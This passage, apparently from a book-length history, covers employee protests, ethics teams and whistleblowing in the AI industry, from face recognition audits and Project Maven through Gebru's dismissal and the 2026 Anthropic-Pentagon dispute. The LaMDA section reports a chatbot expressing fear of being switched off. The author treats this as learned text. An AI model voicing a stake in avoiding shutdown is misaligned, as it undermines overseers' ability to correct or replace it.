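The three named companies improved a lot and also became more accurate overall. Public embarrassment is the likely reason, particularly as each company knew its rivals had seen the same results. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies could also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph. Raji and Buolamwini had not released the image set, but anyone could have rebuilt it from the published description.

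Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's AI services for cloud customers, wrote in January 2019 that the study was misleading. He objected mainly that labelling a face male or female is a different task from matching it to a known person, which is what police use the software for. He also said that the researchers had tested an outdated version and ignored the confidence score. Amazon advised police to accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 99 percent.

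Wood was right that the two tasks differ, and an algorithm's error rate in classifying gender does not establish its error rate in recognizing identity. That December, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of how accurately 189 face recognition algorithms recognized identity. In one-to-one matching, many produced between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though some of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences. Amazon had not submitted its product, so the study could neither confirm nor refute the company's claims about it.

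Amazon's objection about confidence scores was weaker in practice. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's software to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members. The ACLU had left the confidence setting at 80 percent, and Amazon said police should use a much higher one. But 80 percent was the software's default, and Amazon had no way to make a police department change it.

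### Why three companies stopped selling to police in 2020

On 8 June 2020 IBM told Congress that it had left the general face recognition business. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its software, and the next day Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until a federal law regulated the technology. The audits had made these decisions more likely, but the timing had more to do with a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd on 25 May and the nationwide protests against police racism that followed.

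Other pressures had been building. Civil liberties groups had campaigned against Amazon for two years, some of its shareholders and staff had asked it to stop, and San Francisco had banned city agencies from using face recognition in 2019. IBM was reportedly making little money from the product, so it would lose little revenue by leaving. Amazon said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to write rules. Congress passed none, and in 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely.

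The three companies' decisions did not affect much of the market, because police departments bought face recognition mainly from specialist suppliers. In January 2020 Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a black man, in front of his family for a shoplifting he did not commit, after another vendor's software misidentified him. Clearview AI, which had built a huge database from photographs on the web, went on selling to police.

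Some critics also doubted that better accuracy was the right goal, because a face recognition system that works equally well on everyone is a more effective surveillance tool. The people it misidentified least in 2018 may also have had the least to fear from it. Another problem was that IBM responded to *Gender Shades* by assembling a more varied training set of about a million faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, without asking the people in them.

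Auditors also ran legal risks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to exceed authorised access to a computer, and prosecutors had sometimes read this to include breaking a website's terms of service. Four academics sued the government in 2016 because they wanted to create fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination. In March 2020 a federal judge ruled that merely breaking a site's terms was not a crime under the act, although a company could still sue for breach of contract or close an auditor's account. Independent evaluators of frontier models face a harder version of this problem, because the models they most want to test may not be for sale.

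### Google staff and Project Maven

Amazon employees wrote to the company's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in June 2018 asking him to stop selling face recognition to police, but the letter had no immediate effect. Google employees had been much more successful a few weeks earlier in protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Google had joined the project in September 2017 without telling most of its staff. Employees who learned of the work discussed it on internal message boards, and the technology site Gizmodo reported it in March 2018.

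Google said its software flagged images for humans to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". The objectors thought the military could still use the same analysis to choose targets for drone strikes. They opened their letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by stating that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed by early April and more than 4,000 by May, or about one in twenty of the company's staff. Around a dozen employees resigned.

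Managers had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails then put it at $15 million and forecast that it could grow to $250 million a year. In another leaked email, a senior scientist warned colleagues not to mention AI at all when announcing the deal, because the press would seize on "weaponized AI". On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

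Pichai published Google's AI Principles six days later. Google promised not to build weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms" and anything likely to cause overall harm or break international law. It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. The staff had asked for much more. The wording might have allowed a future Maven, since the main purpose of analysing drone footage is arguably to understand it, not to injure people.

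The principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, which may have mattered as much.

Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defence secretary, thought the protesters had the ethics wrong. He asked what they would say if the technology saved hundreds of American lives, and pointed out that Google had just opened an AI centre in China, where the government could take what it wanted. The protest kept Google out of the project for some years, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir, and Maven became one of its largest AI programmes.

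### Dragonfly, the walkout and the ethics council

The next dispute was over a search app for China, codenamed Dragonfly, that most Google employees did not know existed. In August 2018 *The Intercept* reported that a small team was building the app and that it would block results the government disliked. Google had closed its censored Chinese search site in 2010, partly over censorship and hacking. Later reports said that a prototype linked each user's searches to a phone number, which would have made it easy for the police to find anyone who searched for a banned subject.

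About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter saying that they lacked the information to make ethically informed decisions about their work. Jack Poulson, a research scientist who had been working on search for other languages, learned about Dragonfly from the press. He resigned at the end of August and wrote to senators about the project. Google's own privacy staff may have damaged the project more than these protests did. The Dragonfly team had been studying queries typed into a Chinese website that Google owned, without the usual privacy review, and lost access to the data after the privacy staff found out.

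Dragonfly also faced opposition in Washington, where Vice President Mike Pence publicly demanded that Google end it and members of Congress questioned Pichai about it in December 2018. A Google executive told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project. Since conservatives, human rights groups, engineers and the company's privacy staff all opposed it, nobody can say how much the employees' letter contributed to that decision.

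The largest protest was about the treatment of women at work. In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Google had found a sexual misconduct claim against Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android software, to be credible, and had then paid him $90 million when he left in 2014. Rubin denied the claim. On 1 November about 20,000 employees and contractors in some fifty cities walked out. They wanted Google to end forced arbitration, a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They also asked for equal pay, a public report on harassment and an employee representative on the board.

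Google dropped forced arbitration for sexual harassment claims within a week and for all employee disputes the following year. This also mattered to future whistleblowers, because arbitration usually keeps employees' allegations private. The company did not give staff a board seat.

In April 2019 two of the organisers said Google had punished them. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, wrote that her manager had told her she would lose half her team, and that the company reversed this only after she hired a lawyer. Meredith Whittaker, who had also helped organise the Maven letter, wrote that she would have to give up her outside work on AI ethics to stay at the company. Google denied retaliating against either of them, and both had left by the end of July. That November Google fired four other activists, saying they had broken its data security rules. A year later the National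 Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, issued a complaint accusing Google of illegally spying on and firing workers.

The labour board's involvement points to a gap in the law. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees, with or without a union, when they act together over pay and working conditions. The walkout fitted that description, but a letter about drone footage or Chinese censorship fits less easily because it concerns what the company sells and to whom. Google could probably have dismissed some of the Maven protesters legally. It chose not to, which suggests that they were protected mostly by their value to the company.

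Google's attempt to bring in outside ethicists lasted nine days. On 26 March 2019 it announced an eight-member advisory council that would meet four times a year to consider difficult uses of AI. The members included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her statements on transgender people, gay rights and immigration. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned within days. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

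James's defenders saw the petition as an attempt to exclude half the country from a debate about technology that affects everyone. Other critics cared more about the council's design, which gave it no power to stop a product, no guaranteed access to internal plans and no duty to publish its advice. Even with uncontroversial members, the council would have been a weak check, and critics could easily have dismissed it as ethics washing.

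### Why Google gave way, and why that changed

The Maven protest worked partly because few people could do advanced machine learning and many companies wanted to hire them. A Google researcher who resigned could expect another offer quickly, which gave staff complaints the extra force that Hirschman attributed to a credible threat to leave. Senior researchers were also hard to replace as a group, and managers worried about recruitment.

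Google's culture helped the organisers. The company had encouraged staff to argue on internal mailing lists, let them read other teams' documents and held weekly meetings at which anyone could question the founders. Thousands of people could therefore discover a project, discuss it and sign a letter within days. Giving in would also cost Google little, since even the most optimistic forecast for Maven was a fraction of one percent of the $111 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, received in 2017.

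Much of this changed over the next few years. In August 2019 Google told staff to avoid disruptive political arguments at work, and it tightened access to internal documents. In December 2020 it dismissed Timnit Gebru, who by then helped to lead its AI ethics team, which showed that prominence did not protect employees from dismissal. Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023. When employees held sit-ins in April 2024 over a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon shared with the Israeli government, Google fired about 50 people, according to the organisers. The next month around 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking for an end to military contracts, but they got no comparable concession.

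In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on technology that supports national security. Google kept a general commitment to human oversight and international law. The pledge had lasted less than seven years, and Google could drop it without outside approval because it was only company policy.

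### The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

The next large military dispute began when Anthropic refused to accept the Pentagon's terms for using its Claude models. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on 26 February, according to the chronology that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) drew from a later court opinion.

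Employees at rival companies backed Anthropic before the deadline passed. In an open letter, they asked the heads of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the Pentagon's demands. By that evening, the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Organisers verified each signer but let people stay anonymous. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models, according to a *New York Times* report that The Decoder summarised.

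Sam Altman initially said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. OpenAI proposed to enforce them by keeping its models in the cloud, where it could monitor them, and by having researchers with security clearances track how the military used them. *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (Axios, 2026) attributed these proposals to a source and said Pentagon officials would probably object that they gave a private company too much influence over government work. OpenAI nevertheless reached a deal with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, citing surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation. Fortune (2026) reported that by 10 March nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI had signed the open letter, and staff at rival companies had filed a court brief supporting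 Anthropic.

Google also signed. On 1 May the Pentagon named it as one of eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent the deal. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he argued the case with Dean over lunch, proposed a framework that nobody evaluated, and messaged the chief executive when others did not reply. Dean had signed a brief supporting Anthropic. After the deal, Turner writes, Hassabis insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed".

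Turner resigned because he thought the agreement lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Kanchwala (2026) noted in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that about 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed it. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director left over the Pentagon contracts in June, saying management had "lost its moral compass". In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori also quit DeepMind. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she was objecting to current military work, not acting on speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

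The 600 objectors are about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees, compared with roughly 5 percent for the Maven letter in 2018. The comparison is rough, because the letters made different demands and people may have been more afraid to sign in 2026. AI researchers were even better paid by then, so a fall in demand for their skills cannot explain the weaker result. The more likely reasons are that military AI had become a much bigger business, that Google had already dismissed protesters without lasting harm to itself, and that everyone could see what the government was doing to Anthropic.

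On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. President Trump banned the whole government from using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic said the measures cost it billions of dollars in lost sales. It sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

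The courts disagreed about whether this was retaliation. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, and rejected the claim that he had punished Anthropic for its views (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

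The government has a serious argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses lawful technology, but it could have acted on that argument by buying from another company. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

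## Ethicists inside companies, 2019 to 2023

By the time Google dissolved its outside advisory council in 2019, the large technology companies already employed their own ethics staff. Unlike the auditors and most of the protesters, these staff could examine a product before its release.

Ethicists spent much of their time reviewing products before launch. A product team described what it wanted to release, and the ethicist looked for ways it could fail or hurt people, asked for tests and recommended changes. They also did research and wrote documentation. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document published with a model. It states what the model is for, what it should not be used for and how accurate it is for different groups of people. A model card for a face classifier would have shown buyers the accuracy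 gap that *Gender Shades* found. The much longer safety reports that frontier developers now publish grew out of this idea.

An ethicist could usually recommend a delay but not order one. In March 2023, according to the *New York Times*, two Google reviewers advised against releasing the chatbot Bard because it made false and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, who led the review team, changed their report before executives considered it. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks, and that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to launch. Google released Bard that month.

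### What ethics staff told researchers

Companies created many ethics jobs after public scandals, and fear of another scandal remained the ethicists' best argument. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people who worked on ethics, officially or as a personal mission, at companies with more than 1,000 employees. One said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations and found that most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure. Some staff won arguments by asking what would happen if ProPublica found out. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs.

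Metcalf and colleagues thought the industry's beliefs hindered ethics work. The companies where their interviewees worked tended to assume that talented engineers could judge ethical questions themselves, that social problems had technical solutions, and that the market would reward the best product. Ethics staff who accepted these assumptions could end up producing checklists that let engineers feel they had dealt with ethics.

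Ethics staff often faced mundane obstacles. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, nearly all of them current or former ethics staff. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they resisted anything that threatened a launch date. Companies rewarded staff for revenue and user growth, while the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. One intern had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw any. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Another man quit because he expected to find a serious problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection.

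Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Their sample may therefore overrepresent people with a grievance or miss those under the tightest restrictions.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the early studies, staff mostly tested for bias after a scandal or because one colleague cared about it. Studies from 2023 onward describe specialised jobs, routine tests and, in some places, documentation that counts towards performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work lower priority than building and releasing AI. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, so they had little reason to exaggerate this problem. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled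 experiments, so they show what staff do and think but not whether this work makes the products less harmful.

Staff can be an obstacle as well as managers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a study intended to improve the checklists and audits at one technology organisation. The researchers sat in on meetings and found that the more pressing problem was staff who saw no reason to use these tools.

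### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued

The best-known conflict between a company and its ethicists began with a paper about language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict words. The largest models were growing very quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), about 500 times as many as an early version of Google's BERT. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the paper with one of her students and several Google researchers, including Gebru and Mitchell, who co-led the company's ethical AI team.

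In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) began by objecting to how much energy it took to train large models. They argued that the people most exposed to climate change would benefit least from these models. People in the Maldives, for example, might lose their islands to the sea, but nobody was building large models in their language, Dhivehi.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that a huge dataset is not necessarily diverse. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, and two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another dataset had deleted every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which probably removed a lot of harmless writing by gay and transgender people. The paper recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could afford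 to document.

The most disputed argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was that language models understand nothing. The paper argued that a model trained only on text has access to the form of language but not to what it refers to, so it is a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the missing meaning themselves and may trust fluent text that no one is accountable for. For example, Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

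### How Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs

Fortune (2020) pointed out that Google had a commercial interest in the subject, since large language models helped run its search engine. The paper had passed internal review and had already been submitted to a conference. In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google's research division, told Gebru to retract it or take the Google employees' names off it. She gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of the paper's supposed flaws, which he could read to Gebru but not send to her.

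Gebru replied that she would stay if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected, and that otherwise she would agree a leaving date after her holiday. She also sent an angry email to an internal group for women and their allies, telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation and was ending her employment at once. It said parts of the email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

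Gebru said that Google had fired her. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked only to negotiate "a last date". Google chose the date itself and cited her email as the reason for the hurry, so "dismissal" is a fairer description than "resignation".

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said its authors had shared it only a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks (AI News, 2021). Google employees replied that nearly half of all papers went to reviewers with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had only ever checked his papers for confidential material, not for the quality of their citations. Even if Dean was right, the usual remedy for missing citations is to add them. The published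 version does discuss efficiency research, but its authors revised it after the dispute, so it cannot show whether he was right about the draft.

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account after she used a script to search her emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. A company has good reason to stop staff from doing that, but people who allege discrimination also need evidence, and no court has ruled on how to weigh these concerns in her case. The paper came out in March and listed Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with the affiliation "The Aether".

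### What changed afterwards

More than 2,600 Google employees eventually signed an open letter that supported Gebru and accused the company of "research censorship" and "a retaliatory firing" (ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*). In February 2021 Dean apologised for how he had handled her exit. Google said it would grade executives partly on diversity goals and hire more human resources staff, according to Gadgets 360. It did not offer Gebru her job back or publish the findings of its internal investigation.

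The dispute also drew attention to Google's publication rules. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had added a review for "sensitive topics" earlier that year. Researchers who wanted to study bias in Google's own services had to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff first. In at least one case, a manager told authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Google promised clearer rules in 2021, but readers still cannot tell what a company has removed from its published research.

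Several people left in protest, including Bengio, who resigned in April 2021. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, turned down a $60,000 research award from Google, and the groups Black in AI and Queer in AI stopped accepting its sponsorship. These sums meant little to Google, though the loss of respected researchers may have hurt its recruitment. In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations. DAIR can publish freely about the large companies but has no access to their unreleased models.

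California passed the Silenced No More Act in October 2021. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had broken a non-disclosure agreement to describe discrimination at Pinterest, contributed most to the campaign for it. An earlier law had stopped employers from using legal settlements to hide the facts of sexual harassment and sex discrimination, and the new one extended this to harassment and discrimination based on race, disability and other protected characteristics. It also bars departure agreements that prevent people from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. Employers can still protect trade secrets and the size of a settlement. The act would therefore protect an engineer who described racism on her team, but not one who published confidential tests of a dangerous product that is legal to sell.

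### How the paper's arguments have held up

The paper's predictions about energy were right in direction, but one of its most striking figures was far too high. Bender and colleagues quoted an estimate that training one translation model, including the search for its design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021 researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, including Dean, calculated that the true figure was about 88 times lower. The original estimate assumed less efficient equipment and was based on a misunderstanding of how the search worked. Total energy use has still grown quickly. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI.

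Later evidence supported the argument about undocumented data. In 2023 Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of over five billion web images that developers had used to train image generators. Later training methods made language models much less openly offensive but did not remove every bias. In a 2024 *Nature* study, models assigned less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English, even when the prompts did not mention race. Developers did not follow the advice to keep datasets small, and this did not hurt them commercially.

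"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" doubted that ever larger models would bring researchers closer to machines that understand language. Of the paper's claims, this one has held up worst. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving new problems with written proofs, and later models have gone much further. There is also evidence against the idea that text prediction can never produce a model of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

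Bender can reply that meaning requires an intention to communicate, which a program lacks however well it performs. No test result could refute her under that definition, but the definition also gives little basis for predicting what models will be able to do. The paper also described systems trained only to predict text, and developers have since added images, human feedback and practice on problems with checkable answers.

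The paper's warning about readers was sound. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. But the paper underestimated what a capable model might help people do, and its example of "dangerous knowledge" was advice on avoiding tax.

### Axon's ethics board

Outside advisers had more success at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. The company set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and the next year followed its advice not to put face recognition on the cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against letting police try out drones armed with Tasers. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings.

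Within four days Smith had paused the project and nine of the board's 12 members had resigned. Smith said he had wanted to start a public discussion. The members had an advantage over Google's ethicists because they had careers elsewhere and could publish their objections. Many other people also strongly opposed armed drones in schools, so the board was not solely responsible for the pause. The resignations also ended the board's influence over Axon's other products. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

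### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI group, began testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, for hateful and discriminatory language. After long conversations in which it described feelings and a fear of being switched off, he concluded that it was sentient, meaning that it could have experiences of its own. Almost no expert accepted this claim. He told executives in April 2022, and Google looked into the claim and rejected it. Lemoine tried to find a lawyer for LaMDA, spoke to congressional staff and published an edited transcript. Google, which called his claims "wholly unfounded", put him on leave in June and dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

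Lemoine's evidence was weak. LaMDA had learned from human writing, in which people often describe their feelings, so it would probably have done the same whether or not it felt anything. He also invited the answer by telling LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people to know it was sentient. Google had already publicly demonstrated LaMDA speaking as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. In the 1960s, Weizenbaum had seen people confide in a far simpler program.

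A company in this position has to judge the claim and the employee's conduct separately. Google could reasonably punish Lemoine for releasing confidential material, but that did not settle whether his claim was true. Google would have done better to ask people outside the product team to assess the claim, agree beforehand what evidence would count, and publish their reasons. Lemoine would probably still have gone public, but Google would have lost little if the claim was foolish, and the next employee with a strange but better-supported claim would have had somewhere to take it.

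Researchers have since developed better methods for such an assessment. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness and checked AI systems against the list. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. In 2024 Anthropic hired a researcher to work on the welfare of AI models. These developments do not vindicate Lemoine, but they show that a question once embarrassing to raise quickly became respectable.

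### Ethics washing and hidden influence

Critics saw the Google dismissals as proof of ethics washing, since the company had promoted its ethics research until that research threatened an important product. Some insiders partly agreed, including an engineer who told Metcalf and colleagues that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

Defenders reply that the public doesn't see most of the good that in-house ethicists do. Metcalf and colleagues, who were not defenders of the industry, noted that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Ali and colleagues also found the charge too simple, because ethics staff sometimes changed products by persuading individual colleagues.

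The defence is hard to test, but some cases have become public. Twitter users complained in 2020 that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces. The company's ethics researchers, soon led by Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the Rakova study, confirmed a modest bias in 2021, and Twitter largely stopped using the tool. In a larger case, Google executives refused for years to release the chatbot LaMDA or its predecessor to the public, partly because the chatbots did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. After OpenAI's ChatGPT became widely popular in late 2022, Google released Bard within months. The standards had influenced the company, but only until a competitor put it under pressure to release. Companies could make the defence easier to check by publishing how many launches their reviewers had changed, delayed or stopped.

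### Closing and breaking up the teams

From 2022 companies began to close or split up many of these teams. The main cases, apart from OpenAI's Superalignment team, were:

| Date | Company and team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | Meta disbanded the team of about two dozen |
| November 2022 | Twitter, machine learning ethics | Elon Musk dismissed nearly all of it in mass layoffs |
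| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Microsoft dismissed the last seven members of a team that once had about 30 |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Meta moved most members to its generative AI products |
| January 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | Google split up the team that had reviewed Bard |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | OpenAI disbanded the team as its head, Miles Brundage, left |
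| October 2025 | Meta, risk review | Meta cut staff and automated more of their work |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | OpenAI reassigned the small team after about 16 months |

Companies cut some of these teams in wider layoffs, but competition also contributed. In a leaked recording from October 2022, a Microsoft executive told the ethics team that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

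The companies generally said they were moving the work closer to the products, not abandoning it. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said in 2023 that nearly 350 people across the company did such work. The argument has some support, since the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had the most success when they joined a project early. But an ethicist inside a product team may report to the manager whose launch she wants to delay, and each reorganisation breaks up the working relationships she depends on.

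Meta's risk reviewers had a firmer basis than most ethics teams because the company had expanded their work after a $5 billion privacy settlement with the US government in 2019. Meta said it would automate only routine, low-risk decisions and leave new or complicated ones to people.

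## Public warnings and the OpenAI board crisis, 2023

While companies were cutting their ethics teams and hurrying to match ChatGPT, some of the field's best-known researchers warned publicly that the whole industry was moving too fast. These researchers could only try to persuade, whereas OpenAI's directors had legal power over their company. In November 2023 the directors used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned five days later.

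### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

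Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent audits, so that new systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The pause would not have affected AI research in general or products already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

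More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The signatories included Stuart Russell, Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. Elon Musk also signed, although he had registered a new AI company earlier that month. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures.

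The letter included no method for verifying a pause inside private companies, and each developer had reason to fear that its rivals would carry on. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a concession and complained that the letter lacked technical detail. None of the leading developers agreed to stop, and calls for a slowdown returned in 2026.

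### Geoffrey Hinton and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and had worked at Google since 2013. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he had left. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He had once thought it would take 30 to 50 years or more for machines to become more intelligent than people, but now expected it sooner. He had not signed the pause letter because he believed the Chinese would not stop if Americans did.

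Hinton was a critic rather than a whistleblower, because he did not accuse Google of wrongdoing or reveal anything confidential. At 75, he risked much less than a junior engineer would have. His warning carried weight because he understood the technology and no longer had an employer to protect.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories at launch, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but nobody from Amazon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says that staff verified each signatory by email or personal contact.

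The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* to make it easier for experts to voice this fear and to show them how many others shared it. It contained no specific policy demands, so executives could sign without changing their plans. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft. The last three later played a part in Altman's dismissal or his return.

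### What governments did next

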